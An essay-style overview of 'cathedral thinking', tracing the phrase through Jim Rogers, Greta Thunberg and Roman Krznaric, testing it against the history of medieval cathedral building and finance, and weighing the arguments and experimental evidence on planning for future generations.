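# Cathedral thinking: planning projects whose payoff outlasts their planners

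## What the phrase means and who spread it

Cathedral thinking means starting a project and expecting other people to finish or enjoy it after one's death. The name refers to the builders of medieval cathedrals, who are usually said to have laid foundations for churches they would not live to see roofed, though real building times varied a good deal. Since about 2006 people have applied the phrase to climate policy, city planning, space exploration and an Olympic bid. Its three best-known users gave quite different advice under that name: Jim Rogers, who ran a coal-burning American power company; the Swedish climate activist Greta Thunberg; and the philosopher Roman Krznaric.

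The "or" in the definition joins two conditions, one about building time (how long a project takes to complete) and one about payoff time (how long its benefits last). A cathedral can meet both, but many things meet only one. A bridge may take three years to build and carry traffic for a hundred and fifty. Long payoff time is the easier condition to meet, because the makers of almost anything solid can expect strangers to enjoy it after they die. King, in *Aspiring vision*, quotes a Macmillan dictionary definition that covers long-term projects carried out for the benefit of "future generations" and does not mention who finishes them. King adds the harder condition, that most of the people who worked on such projects knew they would never see the result.

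Who coined the phrase is unclear, and the comparison itself is older. Isegoria's blog post *The Next Magic Kingdom, Future Perfect* (November 2005) quotes a computer designer who argued that people in the Middle Ages could leave a cathedral for their grandchildren to finish, but that technology now changes so fast that nobody believes a three-generation project would stay relevant. The phrase was in print by October 2006, in a report about Rogers, though that doesn't show that Rogers coined it. Waterbucket, a Canadian site on water management, calls Rick Antonson, who headed Tourism Vancouver for twenty years, the "originator". Vancouver Is Awesome's *Vancouver, are there any cathedral thinkers among us?* gives Antonson's version, which is gentler than most: doing something good today that one may not be around to complete. His example is the group of residents who bid for the Olympics in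 1960, four decades before the city's bid succeeded.

### Rogers and the coal company

Foss (2006), in *Gas emission caps expected*, reported for the Associated Press that Rogers, then chief executive of Duke Energy in Charlotte, North Carolina, had adopted "cathedral thinking". Foss wrote that Rogers saw global warming as an expensive problem for power companies but also as a chance for the industry to leave later generations an environmental legacy to be proud of, like Notre-Dame in Paris or St Peter's in Rome.

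By May 2008 Rogers was recommending the idea to Silicon Valley. The dictionary entry *cathedral thinking* from A Way with Words quotes a column published that month by Chris O'Brien of the *San Jose Mercury News*, who cringed when he first heard the term because he expected an awkward religious metaphor. Instead, Rogers talked about touring the great cathedrals of Europe, where it struck him that the person who imagined the building often died before it stood, but had described it well enough to set several generations working on it. This is a theory of leadership in which a founder recruits the people who will do the work by giving them a picture of the finished thing.

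The phrase was an unusual one for the head of a company that relied so heavily on coal. In *Testimony of James E. Rogers* (2007), he told a Senate committee that coal had supplied 71 percent of Duke's electricity the year before and that Duke was the country's third-largest coal consumer. He also asked Congress to limit carbon emissions through a cap-and-trade law, under which the government sets a ceiling on total emissions and lowers it over time, and companies trade permits to emit. When Foss's report appeared, Rogers was chairing the Edison Electric Institute, the industry's main trade association, which was lobbying against any mandatory ceiling. A few months later he helped launch the U.S. Climate Action Partnership, an alliance of large companies and environmental groups that, according to Grist, proposed cutting emissions by 60 to 80 percent by mid-century.

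In his Senate testimony, Rogers urged Congress to begin the cap at once but tighten it gradually, so that new technologies had time to develop. He said the country had taken more than a century to build its power system and would not remake it in a decade. He also wanted Congress to hold down the price of permits and give most of them free to the utilities that burned the most coal.

Meanwhile Duke was planning two new 800-megawatt coal units at Cliffside, west of Charlotte. In January 2007 the Climate Action Partnership published principles that "strongly" discouraged plants that, like Cliffside, could not easily capture their carbon dioxide. In Electricity Forum's *Duke Energy CEO discourages coal-fired generation*, Gudrun Thompson of the Southern Environmental Law Center said of Rogers's two positions, "They're blatantly inconsistent with each other." The partnership then softened its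 wording because the original appeared to target Duke's project among others, according to a *Charlotte Observer* passage quoted in Facing South's *The hypocrisy of (coal) power* (2007). State regulators approved one of the two units.

These critics attacked the pace, without attacking the cathedral image by name. Foss had already noted in 2006 that the philosophy might not bring results as fast as environmentalists would like. After Rogers appeared on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy (2009) complained in a post that he wanted a cap but also wanted to take his time, and that he wanted a carbon price too low to change anything. In the same interview, Rogers admitted that Duke had put no money into carbon-capture technology, though his plans for coal depended on it. He rejected the demand that companies stop building coal plants at once, saying it "can't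 get done, won't get done."

The most serious objection to the metaphor is that it makes people patient about completion, which is risky when delay adds carbon dioxide to the air. Creative Loafing reported that Duke broke ground at Cliffside on 25 March, the same date as an open letter to Rogers from the climate scientist James Hansen. In the note that introduced the letter, Hansen (2008) argued that burning coal more slowly or more efficiently does not help, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long. On that view, only the total burned matters, and most of the remaining coal has to stay in the ground unless plants capture their emissions. A cathedral finished thirty years late is still a cathedral, but thirty more years of burning coal leave more carbon in the air than there would otherwise have been.

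Part of Rogers's reply is in the original report. A longer version of Foss's article, republished as *Power company CEO ready for carbon diet* on a site called NBC News Clone, says that recognizing the need for immediate action on global warming is an important aspect of cathedral thinking. The wording is the reporter's, but it fits what Rogers said elsewhere. He told Grist that "sooner is better" for a climate law, since companies were then choosing plants that would run for half a century or more. On Cliffside, Davis's *The passionate pragmatist* records Rogers's argument that Duke would have to replace every plant it owned by 2050 anyway, and that the only question was the order. The new unit would add 825 megawatts and let the company close 1,000 megawatts of dirtier capacity.

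That is a better answer to the charge of hypocrisy than to Hansen. A more efficient unit helps only if less coal gets burned over its whole life, and Thompson told Davis she worried that it would lock in 40 or 50 years of very high emissions when cleaner alternatives existed. Whatever Rogers had in mind for the industry, he was building a coal unit, which by the two measures has a short building time and a very long period of consequences.

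His wider record is mixed too. He lobbied hard for a climate bill that passed the House in 2009 and died in the Senate, and he opposed an earlier one that gave Duke fewer free permits than it wanted. Davis also describes a letter in which Rogers asked his board what Duke should do if he was wrong about climate change. He concluded that little would differ over the next five years, and he took this as a sign that the strategy was robust. A sceptic could conclude instead that cathedral thinking had not changed Duke's plans very much. In early 2013, his last year in the job, Duke announced that it would close two of its dirtiest North Carolina coal plants two years ahead of schedule. "I'm rushing to leave a legacy," he said in Charlotte Magazine's *Jim Rogers' Closing Act*. In the same article, Jim Warren of the environmental group NC WARN said Rogers had yet to realise how urgent the problem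 was.

### Thunberg's deadline

For some years the phrase was used mainly in business. Morgan (2015), in *Cathedral Thinking*, an article for the centennial of a cathedral in Minnesota, remarked that it was heard more from Duke Energy, Ford and TEDx speakers than in churches. Thunberg used it outside business at the age of sixteen, when she spoke at the European Parliament in Strasbourg on 16 April 2019, the day after Notre-Dame burned. Referring to the fire, she said that Notre-Dame would be rebuilt and that she hoped its foundations were strong, but she feared that civilisation's were not.

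Thunberg (2019) uses the phrase once, near the end of *Cathedral Thinking*, when she calls for the determination to act now and start on the foundations, even though "we may not know all the details" of the ceiling. She argues that lacking a complete design is no excuse for waiting. She takes from the medieval story the builders' willingness to begin under uncertainty, but leaves out their patience and doesn't mention that they would die before the cathedral was finished.

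The building time Thunberg had in mind was about a decade, and only the payoff was on a cathedral's scale. She opened the speech by saying she wanted her audience to panic. She then said that in 10 years, 259 days and 10 hours, at the end of 2029, humanity would set off an irreversible chain reaction unless it made sweeping changes, including cutting carbon dioxide emissions by at least half. Thunberg would still be in her twenties by then. The exact date was her own, and she conceded in the same passage that the point of no return might come somewhat sooner or later.

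Thunberg disagreed with Rogers about pace. He wanted the cap to tighten as fast as technology arrived. She told the politicians that people whose house was falling down would not be "arguing about phasing out coal in fifteen or eleven years", or staking everyone's future on inventions that did not yet exist. She noted that the calculations behind her own deadline already assumed machines that would remove huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air, at a scale nobody had achieved. Both wanted to start before all the necessary technology existed, but Rogers took the gap as a reason to pace the work, and Thunberg took it as a reason to cut whatever emissions could already be cut.

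### Krznaric's six ways to think long

Krznaric made the phrase the name of a category. He summarised his 2020 book, *The Good Ancestor*, in an essay for the Long Now Foundation, an American organisation that promotes long-term thinking and where he is a research fellow. The foundation's flagship project is a clock designed to keep accurate time for 10,000 years, and the foundation writes years with five digits, so 2013 appears as 02013. The cathedral comparison had already appeared on its site. In a post titled *Taking the longpath*, Brown (2013) reported Ari Wallach's contrast between a cathedral, unfinished until long after its designer's death, and a showy suburban house that people build, lose to the bank and abandon within a generation.

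Krznaric's complaint was that experts kept calling for long-term thinking without being able to say what it was. His answer lists six kinds:

- deep-time humility, a sense of how brief human history is beside the planet's;
- a legacy mindset, the wish that strangers in the future will remember one well;
- intergenerational justice, which concerns what the living owe to those who come after;
- cathedral thinking, the planning of projects beyond a human lifetime;
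- holistic forecasting, the mapping of several possible paths for civilisation;
- a transcendent goal, something for all the planning to serve, which for Krznaric is a good life within the limits of one planet.

He contrasts these with six causes of short-termism, the habit of giving too much weight to near-term results. They include election cycles, speculative finance and phone distractions.

He also defines "long-term" as at least a hundred years, because that is about the length of a long human life, and anyone planning past it has to picture a future they can influence but not take part in. This minimum doesn't quite fit his account of cathedral thinking, which covers projects with horizons of "decades and even centuries", like those of builders who knew they were unlikely to see the work finished. A thirty-year project has a horizon of decades but falls short of the hundred-year minimum,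 and a young founder might well live to see it finished.

### The examples, timed

Krznaric's examples are similarly loose. He counts London's Victorian sewers, the Svalbard seed vault in the Arctic and the campaign for women's votes in Britain as cathedral thinking, but puts the Future Library, an art project in Norway, under the legacy mindset.

| Project | Building time | Payoff time | Did the founders expect others to finish it? |
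|---|---|---|---|
| London's sewers | under 20 years | about 150 years so far | No |
| Svalbard seed vault | about 2 years | at least 1,000 years intended | No |
| Votes for women in Britain | over 50 years | open-ended | No, they wanted the vote at once |
| Future Library | 100 years, by design | begins in 2114 | Yes |

The sewers were an emergency response to the Great Stink of 1858, when the smell of the Thames became unbearable. They were well built, and their chief engineer, Joseph Bazalgette, lived to see the system finished. Krznaric half admits that they fit the phrase poorly when he jokes that one might call this "sewer thinking". The vault, which holds seeds from more than 6,000 species inside a mountain, was also quick to build and is meant to outlast everyone involved. Both are impressive, and there is a good case for wanting more projects like them, but neither required anyone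 to start a job and trust strangers to finish it. A government that wanted to copy them would need good engineers and a generous budget for materials, but would not have to persuade its successors to carry on building.

The suffrage campaign, by contrast, took a long time without anyone planning it that way. By Krznaric's dates, women formed the first organisation in Manchester in 1867 and waited more than half a century for the vote. They would have accepted it in 1868, but their opponents delayed it. If cathedral thinking means expecting a long wait from the start, the campaign does not count, though some campaigners must have become cathedral thinkers decades in, when they realised they were working for their daughters.

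The Future Library meets both conditions. Each year for a hundred years, beginning with Margaret Atwood, a writer deposits a new work that nobody may read until 2114, when the organisers will print the whole collection on paper from a thousand trees planted outside Oslo. Neither Katie Paterson, the artist who devised the project, nor most adults now alive can expect to see the books. No amount of money could bring the ending forward without spoiling the project, and it will fail unless people not yet born keep choosing writers and looking after the trees. Krznaric puts it under another heading, although it is the one example with the structure of the medieval story, probably because he sorts by motive and Paterson's project is so plainly a gift to strangers.

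Krznaric thinks cathedral thinking also needs the right motive, and warns that it can serve "narrow and self-serving ends". His examples are Hitler, who hoped for a Thousand Year Reich, North Korea's rulers, who have kept power in the family for generations, and Gus Levy, once head of the investment bank Goldman Sachs, who boasted that the firm was "long-term greedy, not short-term greedy". Levy is the weakest example, since by Krznaric's own account a company's long term seldom exceeds ten years. The Reich is enough to support his point, because its planned span was longer than that of almost everything in the table.

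So Krznaric wants other ways of thinking to guide cathedral thinking, above all intergenerational justice. He explains it partly by comparing the around 100 billion people who have lived and died in the past 50,000 years with the 6.75 trillion or so who will be born in the next 50,000 if this century's birth rate holds. Longtermists, who hold that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority, also argue from scale. He also points to the practice among some Native American peoples, such as the Oglala Lakota, of weighing a decision's effects seven generations on. A planner who takes either idea seriously has to ask how a project will affect the people who inherit it, as well as whether it will last.

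That easily settles the case of the Reich but is less conclusive about Cliffside. In a 2015 book quoted in Duke Today's *Remembering Jim Rogers, Senior Fellow at Duke University* (2019), Rogers wrote that for decades he had put his decisions to a "grandchildren's test", asking how they would affect other people's lives long after he was gone. By his own account, he was already asking Krznaric's question when he was building the coal unit.

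## How medieval cathedrals were built, and what that does to the comparison

Christian History Institute's *God's Glory in Wood and Stone* repeats the usual story that the people who began a cathedral knew they would never see it finished. Durham World Heritage Site is a little more careful, and says that few of those who worked on one expected to see it completed. The reasoning is that cathedrals took decades or centuries to build, so the people who started them must have known they would not see them finished. This holds only if building times were reliably long and the founders could foresee that.

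Medieval cathedrals took anywhere from a few decades to several centuries to build. In June 1194 a fire destroyed most of the old cathedral at Chartres, south-west of Paris. According to Chartres Tourisme's *History of Chartres cathedral*, masons completed the structure of its replacement in 1221. Stoddard similarly says the vaults were virtually complete after 26 years, so a mason who started at twenty could have seen them nearly finished at forty-six. The main body of Salisbury cathedral, in England, also went up within a long working life. Cologne's builders, however, stopped for centuries with the church half built. Notre-Dame in Paris falls between these extremes. Citizens began building it in 1163, according to the university textbook *A History of Western Society*.

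| Cathedral | Begun | Usual finishing date | Span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartres | 1194 | 1221 (structure only) | 27 years |
| Lichfield | 1195 | 1350 | 155 years |
| Notre-Dame, Paris | 1163 | 14th century | well over a century |
| York | 1220 | 1475 | 255 years |
| Cologne | 1248 | 19th century | about six centuries, with a long halt |

The finishing dates are less definite than they look. Chartres went up faster than any other building in the table, but its designers seem to have planned nine towers and it has two, so by the original plan it is unfinished. Art historians disagree about why the other towers were never built; some think taste turned against big clusters of spires after about 1220.

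The founders also did not always choose when to build. The cathedral at Chartres had burned, and a fire on 6 May 1210 damaged the one at Reims beyond repair. The clergy in both places needed a replacement, and they started a bigger church.

Slow cathedrals were slow mostly because money was short. Rijpma, Buringh and colleagues (2017), in *Church building and the economy during Europe’s ‘Age of the Cathedrals’, 700-1500*, treat church building as an index of economic activity. Their 2020 journal version covers 1,695 churches across Western Europe. Construction grew rapidly in the twelfth century, levelled off by 1300, fell steeply when famine and then the Black Death struck, and picked up again in the early 1400s. The data combine new churches with work on old ones, so they can't show why any single site was slow, but they are consistent with builders working as fast as their income allowed.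 Disasters also caused delays. Repairs to Lincoln cathedral after an earthquake in 1185 went on until 1330.

Some founders probably did expect to die before their cathedrals were finished. By the middle of the thirteenth century, most people in Paris had never known Notre-Dame without builders, and a bishop starting a similar church could see how long his own might take. But there is little sign that anyone wanted to build slowly. The Future Library takes a hundred years because its founder designed it to. A medieval bishop accepted a long building time because he wanted a very large church, and would gladly have had it sooner.

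### How the work kept going

Masons usually began with the choir, the part around the high altar where the clergy sang the daily services. They could close it off with a temporary wall and hand it over, often while the old nave still stood at the other end. If the money stopped then, the clergy still had somewhere to worship. Prak (2008), in *Megastructures of the Middle Ages*, dates what was presumably the first Gothic project to 1136, when work started on a new choir for the church of Saint-Denis, near Paris.

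They also needed someone to look after the money between one bishop and the next. This was the job of the "fabric", a works office with its own funds and often its own land. According to Catholic Answers' *Fabrica Ecclesiae*, churches in fifth-century Italy already split their common income into four parts and reserved one for the upkeep of the building. By the later Middle Ages the fabric had several permanent sources of income, which did not depend on the current bishop's interest in architecture. The contents list of *Financing cathedral building in the Middle Ages*, a study by the historian Wim Vroom, includes admission dues, fines and the revenues of posts left vacant by dead canons, the clergy who ran a cathedral.

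The office had many problems to deal with. At York in 1344 the chapter heard that labourers had gone on strike, that timber, stone and lime had disappeared, and that the master mason had lost control of the men. Around 1410 the king lent York his own master mason, and the locals conspired to kill him and killed his assistant.

Later masons also changed the design as they went. *Mega-structures of the Middle Ages* (2011), the published version of Prak's paper, explains why they had to. Construction drawings covered only details, and builders' manuals hardly existed before the late fifteenth century, so masons passed on what they knew in person. That knowledge had to be fairly simple, and masons worked by combining standard modules and testing the result on site. Prak also criticises historians who credit a whole cathedral to one designer, because the work usually took many generations and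 the builders in charge changed many times. Even Chartres, which was built fast, took forty-six campaigns to reach the high vaults, by the count in Creation of Gothic's *Units of construction*, or nearly two a year, at a little under three million modern dollars each.

This fits poorly with Rogers's idea that a founder's description keeps several generations at work. Most cathedrals had no such description, and later generations did not feel bound by what they inherited. *A History of Western Society* notes that many of these churches show the styles of two or even three centuries. Thunberg's remark about starting before anyone knows the details of the ceiling is closer to how masons worked.

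### Florence's dome

In the fourteenth century, the works office of Florence's cathedral settled on a dome that nobody knew how to build. It would have eight sides, be about as wide as the Pantheon's in Rome, and start much higher above the ground. The office also ruled out flying buttresses, the external props that held up the walls of French cathedrals. Masons normally built a dome over a timber frame, called centring, which carried the masonry until the last stones locked it together. A frame for this span would have taken an enormous amount of heavy timber and might have sagged under its own weight.

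The Florentines kept building the parts they knew how to build. They finished the nave and raised the great piers and the drum that would support the dome, and each course of stone committed them further to an opening they did not know how to cover. Roughly two generations after fixing the dome's size, the works office held a competition for a way to build it.

Filippo Brunelleschi, a goldsmith by training, proposed to build the dome without centring. His masons built two shells, one inside the other, and raised them together in rings. A completed ring holds itself up because its bricks press against one another and cannot fall inward. While a ring is still open, though, the newest bricks can slide off the sloping course below. To prevent this, the masons set some bricks upright at intervals, in a herringbone pattern, so that they gripped the finished work and pinned the new bricks between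 them until the ring closed. A dome also pushes outward at its base. Since Brunelleschi could not use buttresses, he ran chains of stone, iron and timber around the dome inside the masonry, like hoops on a barrel. The dome closed within twenty years of the competition, but Brunelleschi died before the lantern on top was finished.

The men who chose the size did not know any of this. They had a rich wool guild supporting them, an office that would outlive them, and a nave that the city could use in the meantime. They could also leave the hardest problem until last, which gave somebody time to solve it. This was still a gamble, because a competition to find a solution could fail to produce a winner.

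### Beauvais, Siena and survivorship bias

The builders of Beauvais, north of Paris, wanted the highest vaults of any Gothic cathedral. Part of the vaulting collapsed in 1284, and engineers still argue about the cause. Masons rebuilt it with extra piers. A later generation spent its money on a huge tower over the crossing, which also fell. Nobody ever built the nave, so Beauvais today is a very tall choir and transept that end in a wall.

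Siena, Florence's rival, started an enlargement so big that the existing cathedral would have become the crossing arm of the new one. The Black Death arrived about a decade later and killed much of the city's population. The new walls and piers also proved too weak, and the Sienese abandoned the enlargement. Some of its arches still stand in the open air beside the old cathedral, which the Sienese never stopped using.

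Florence and Siena made rather similar bets before anyone knew the outcome. Judging such bets by famous cathedrals is survivorship bias, which means drawing conclusions from the cases that lasted and overlooking the failures. If a hundred towns start churches they do not know how to finish, and twenty find a way, a traveller who visits only those twenty will conclude that this approach works very well, when it succeeds one time in five. Those numbers are invented, but according to the textbook many large cathedrals were never complete, and Rogers got his idea on a tour of the great ones.

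This bias affects cathedrals less than most projects because an unfinished cathedral is conspicuous. Even unfinished, the cathedrals at Beauvais and Siena gave their clergy a working church. So the bias inflates estimates of how often the founders' plans succeeded more than estimates of how useful their buildings were.

### Who paid

In *Financing Cathedral Building in the Middle Ages*, Vroom finds that the largest share of the money came from the diocese, the district of parishes around the cathedral. The bishop, the chapter, and sometimes the prince and the city also contributed. To raise money, clergy took relics out for display, held trade fairs and sent out professional collectors, some of whom kept a large cut. From the mid-twelfth century the Church also granted indulgences, which reduced the penalty for sins, to people who helped to build. In 1349–50 Exeter cathedral paid a scribe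 eight shillings to copy out 800 of them for contributors. Rouen's "Tower of Butter" owes its name to people who paid for permission to eat butter during Lent.

These donors were getting something for themselves, even if they also wanted to help posterity. An indulgence took effect for the donor whatever became of the tower, and a pilgrim who paid to see a relic saw it the same day. The fundraisers paid for a distant result by selling something immediate. Modern planners who ask people to give purely for the benefit of strangers in two hundred years are asking for more than the medieval clergy usually did.

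Some townspeople resented the clergy who were building their cathedrals. At Reims, masons were working on the upper parts of the cathedral's east end when the townspeople rose against the archbishop and chapter. A chronicle in Creation of Gothic's *Reims, Notre-Dame* records that in 1233 people who feared an inquiry into usury turned on the clergy and forced the canons to flee for their lives on 9 November. *Power and the Archdiocese*, which draws on the art historian Barbara Abou-El-Haj, adds that they attacked the dean and canons during a funeral procession, broke into the cloister, and threw merchants who kept serving the chapter into the river to drown.

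The quarrel was more about money-lending and self-government than about any single charge for the cathedral. Still, the townspeople were fighting the men who were building it, and they lost heavily. According to *Order Restored and Penance Coerced*, the clergy in 1236 demanded an indemnity of 10,000 pounds, over three times what Chartres had paid after a riot in 1210. They also made the citizens give up their municipal government and submit to repeated public humiliation. Two years later the town revolted again. This history makes it hard to see the cathedral as a community's shared gift to its descendants.

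The overall economic burden is uncertain. Prak estimates that all building in the medieval Latin West, including churches, took up perhaps as much as 5 percent of the economy. A thesis, *How Much did the Gothic Churches Cost?*, estimates that Gothic churches alone took up 21.5 percent of the Paris Basin's economy between 1100 and 1250, when the Church built more than 1,400 of them there. The two figures could both be right because the region was exceptional, but a fifth of a poor farming economy for 150 years is a startling amount, and it would take very good evidence to establish it. Rijpma and colleagues leave open whether the building boom helped the economy or burdened it.

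### The oaks of New College

Advocates of long-term planning often tell a story about New College, Oxford, founded in 1379. Brand, in *The Beams of New College*, attributes it to the anthropologist Gregory Bateson. In the story, beetles had infested the oak beams of the dining hall, and the fellows despaired of finding replacements that large. They sent for the college forester, who had been expecting the request. The founders had planted a grove of oaks to replace the beams, and for five hundred years each forester had told the next not to cut them. The story ends with the line "That's the way to run a culture". The British politician David Cameron retold it in a party conference speech.

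The college's archivist, Jennifer Thorp, called the tale a "myth" in 2008, according to the student newspaper Cherwell. Muffett's *The beams in the roof of New College, Oxford* reproduces the archive's version. In 1859 the students reported that the hall roof needed repair. Three years later the senior fellow, on his annual tour of the estates, had the largest oaks cut from woods in Buckinghamshire. The college had owned those woods only since 1441, some sixty years after the college was founded, and nobody had set the trees aside for the hall.

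An earlier repair undermines the story just as much. Builders had already renewed the roof in 1786, according to British History Online's *New College*. Atlas Obscura's *Oak Beams, New College Oxford* reports that they used pitch pine, apparently because they could not get large enough oak. If a reserved grove had existed, they would have had reason to use it then.

The foresters practised ordinary good management. They grew oak among hazel and ash, cut the hazel and ash for poles every 20 to 25 years, and let the oaks stand for 150 years or more until somebody needed big timber. No one had to predict the beetles or pass on a secret instruction, and the woods earned money throughout. When Brand asked the college whether it had planted a new grove for next time, neither the archivist nor the clerk of works knew.

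### The Sagrada Família

The Sagrada Família, a church in Barcelona, best fits the popular picture, but it is modern. Antoni Gaudí took it over from Francisco de Paula del Villar in 1883, replaced Villar's conventional design with his own, and worked on it until he died in 1926. He knew for decades that he would not finish the church. At least six more people have led the project since, according to *Ideas that Span Generations* (innovationinmission, 2026).

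Gaudí left plaster models of the Sagrada Família to guide his successors, but attackers smashed them and burned his workshop during the Spanish Civil War, so later architects had to reconstruct his intentions from fragments. They have also used computers and cutting machines that he did not have, and some critics doubt that the result is still his.

On 10 June 2026, a hundred years to the day after Gaudí died, Pope Leo XIV blessed the Tower of Jesus Christ, the central tower of the Sagrada Família. Mares, in *Pope Leo blesses Sagrada Familia's Tower of Jesus*, reported that it stands more than 564 feet high. The tower makes the Sagrada Família the world's tallest church. The church is still unfinished, though Anguera (2026), in *Sagrada Familia's tallest tower blessed by Pope Leo XIV*, described it as nearing completion.

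## The case for starting what you cannot finish, and the objections

The case for starting a project that one does not expect to finish has four premises:

- some valuable things need more than a lifetime of work;
- later people will probably carry the work on;
- starting now beats waiting;
- the living may commit their successors.

If all of them hold, and the result is worth its cost, somebody should begin. The argument applies only to projects that take a long time to build, so nobody needs it to justify London's sewers.

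### Work that takes longer than a life

The claim that some things need more than a lifetime is easiest to defend for things that grow. Large wooden warships needed timber from oaks about 200 years old, according to the International Oak Society, and more money could not have grown one in fifty years. Buildings are a weaker case, because most slow cathedral projects were short of money. A building that takes two centuries could usually be finished sooner if a patron valued it enough to fund it faster.

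Some critics of longtermism accept that a few things take a long time but deny that planning for them has done much good. They think the best way to help the future is to solve the problems of one's own day. People tamed fire to keep warm and cook. They began writing largely to keep count of what they owned, and printers set up presses because copying by hand could not meet the demand for books. Manufacturers in the Industrial Revolution wanted to get rich. All this helped later generations enormously, though hardly anyone involved was working for them.

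The list shows that lasting benefits don't require long-range planning. It is much weaker evidence that such planning is useless, because few people were trying it and whoever draws up the list picks the examples. The critics argue more convincingly that people who aim at the distant future often misjudge what will help. A conscientious planner in 1960, worried about waste that stays radioactive for thousands of years, might have spent a career blocking nuclear power stations and left the world burning more coal. Someone working for the year 2200 can't use the results to correct mistakes, whereas engineers who set out to remove a smell from the Thames learn fairly soon whether they have succeeded.

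The longer a project takes to build, the more can also go wrong. At Siena, an extension small enough to finish in eight years would have been in use before the Black Death arrived.

### Whether anyone carries on

Continuation risk is the chance that later people stop, redirect or lose a project before it pays off. Small yearly risks compound. A project with a 99 percent chance of surviving each year has about a 37 percent chance of lasting a century (0.99^100). At 98 percent a year, the chance falls to about 13 percent. Few founders could tell which of these yearly rates applied to their project.

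Medieval clergy reduced the potential loss from an unfinished cathedral by using the choir before the rest was built. Suppose a project is worth 100 units and has a 99 percent chance of surviving each year. If all the value arrives in year 100, the expected value is about 37 units. If the builders deliver 20 units every 20 years instead, the first 20 have an 82 percent chance of arriving and the last 20 have a 37 percent chance, so the expected total is about 57.

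| Chance of continuing each year | Chance of lasting 100 years | Expected worth if all 100 units come at the end | Expected worth if 20 come every 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.90 | 90 | 94 |
| 99% | 0.37 | 37 | 57 |
| 98% | 0.13 | 13 | 35 |

Usable stages matter most for projects that are less likely to be finished. At 99.9 percent they add very little, while at 98 percent they multiply the expected value by more than two and a half. A church that has to be usable at every stage is usually harder to design, but at 99 percent the builders could give up about a third of the total value to get usable stages and still come out ahead.

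These sums count a benefit in year 100 as heavily as one today. Anyone who discounts the future by 1 percent a year can use the 98 percent row instead of the 99 percent row, because the discount shrinks a distant payoff about as much as an extra 1 percent annual risk does.

The calculations also assume the same risk every year, which is more doubtful. Suppose half of all projects have a 99.9 percent chance of surviving each year and the other half have a 98 percent chance. About 52 percent will last a century, compared with 35 percent if every project had the average yearly chance. The riskier projects mostly fail early, so one that reaches its fiftieth year is probably one of the safer ones. This is encouraging for people deciding whether to continue building a cathedral, but less helpful for those deciding whether to start one.

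Building in usable stages can raise or lower the risk that a project is never finished. A working choir gives the clergy a reason to look after the site and keep raising money, but it also makes finishing less urgent, which may be partly why Beauvais Cathedral never got its nave.

### What people leave for strangers

To study how willing people are to provide for their successors, researchers have used games in which one group of players can leave something for the next. In a 2014 paper, *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues gave each group of five players a pool of 100 units, from which each player could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or less in total, the pool refilled for another five people; otherwise, every later group got nothing. Each round had an 80 percent chance of being followed by another.

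Sixty-eight percent of the players took their fair share of 10 units or fewer, but if four people take 10 and one takes 20, they use up 60 units and destroy the pool. Of the 18 games that went on to a second group, only 4 still had a full pool, and no pool lasted until the fourth group. The researchers then had each group vote on how much to take and gave every player the median amount voted for, and all 20 pools survived for as long as the games ran.

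When the vote bound only three players in each group, most of the benefit disappeared. In simulations based on the players' real decisions, 84 percent of pools lasted 15 generations when the vote bound everyone, against 1.5 percent when it bound only three. Most players were already willing to provide for strangers but lacked a way to restrain the few who weren't.

The result has held up fairly well. FORRT's *Cooperating with the future*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists one repeat, from 2018, which succeeded. It was part of a project that reran 21 prominent experiments. Eight of the repeats failed, and the effects were about half as large as in the originals, according to the Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018). In Lohse and Waichman's *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation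 with the future* (2020), players paid in for later groups instead of taking out. Groups seldom paid enough, and letting players punish members of their own generation only partly solved the problem.

How much people will give up for their successors also depends on who those successors are. Imada, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation*, offered 1,393 people a choice between 3,600 points, which would reduce what a future player could earn, and 2,700 points, which would not. When the future player belonged to their own group, 58 percent took the smaller sum. That fell to 49 percent when they knew nothing about the player and 41 percent when the player came from the other group. The groups were trivial, based on whether people preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. A bishop in 1200 could assume that his successors would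 be Catholics in the same town, but people planning for humanity in 2300 can't assume that their successors will belong to their own group.

Other experiments test ways to make people more generous towards the future. Zaval, Markowitz and Weber (2015), in *How Will I Be Remembered?*, recruited 312 people and had some of them write a short essay about what they wanted future generations to remember them for. Everyone then said how much of a possible $10 bonus they would give to a tree-planting charity. The essay writers offered $3.34 on average, compared with $2.31 from the others. But the others had written nothing, so writing itself might explain some of the gap. Wickersham, Zaval and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of place and legacy framing on climate action*, dealt with this by having the comparison group explain how to make scrambled eggs. Among 988 people, the legacy essay still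 raised donations a little.

A larger test was less encouraging. For *Responsibility to future generations*, researchers registered their analysis in advance and divided 3,175 people among six tasks. Writing the legacy essay raised the average donation by 26 cents, too little to rule out chance. Writing a letter to someone who would be 28 in 2050 raised it by 49 cents, a reliable difference. Reading 385 words of *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill's book on longtermism, made people more supportive of environmental policies but did not reliably change how much they gave.

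The motive may also matter. In another version of the game, Zha, Li and Zhang (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Ownership of Nature and Legacy Motivation*, gave each player 10 tokens. People who had first written about making a difference to later generations contributed 6.48 tokens, compared with 5.67 in the comparison group. Those who had written about how later generations would remember them contributed 6.01, not reliably more than the comparison group. This pattern would suit cathedral projects, since nobody remembers most of the people who work on them.

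All these experiments took minutes and used small sums, and no participant had to finish a job someone else had begun. A successor in Hauser's game inherits a full pool and owes nothing, whereas a bishop's successor inherited a half-built church and had to pay for the rest. Every generation of players also had the same goal and the same rules. The games therefore can't show what happens when successors stop caring about the goal or find a better way to reach it, both of which are likely over a century.

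### The faster ship

Even if successors would carry on a project, it might be better to let them start it. In spaceflight, for example, a crew that leaves for another star today may arrive to find people who set out a century later in a faster ship. If every crew expects a later ship to overtake it, nobody leaves. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, calls this an incentive trap.

But a crew that waits too long will arrive later, even in a faster ship. Suppose that ships get faster by a fraction *g* each year and that the trip would now take *T* years. Waiting one year shortens the trip by about *g* × *T* years. Waiting gets the crew there sooner as long as *g* × *T* is more than one, so the crew should leave when the trip takes about 1/*g* years.

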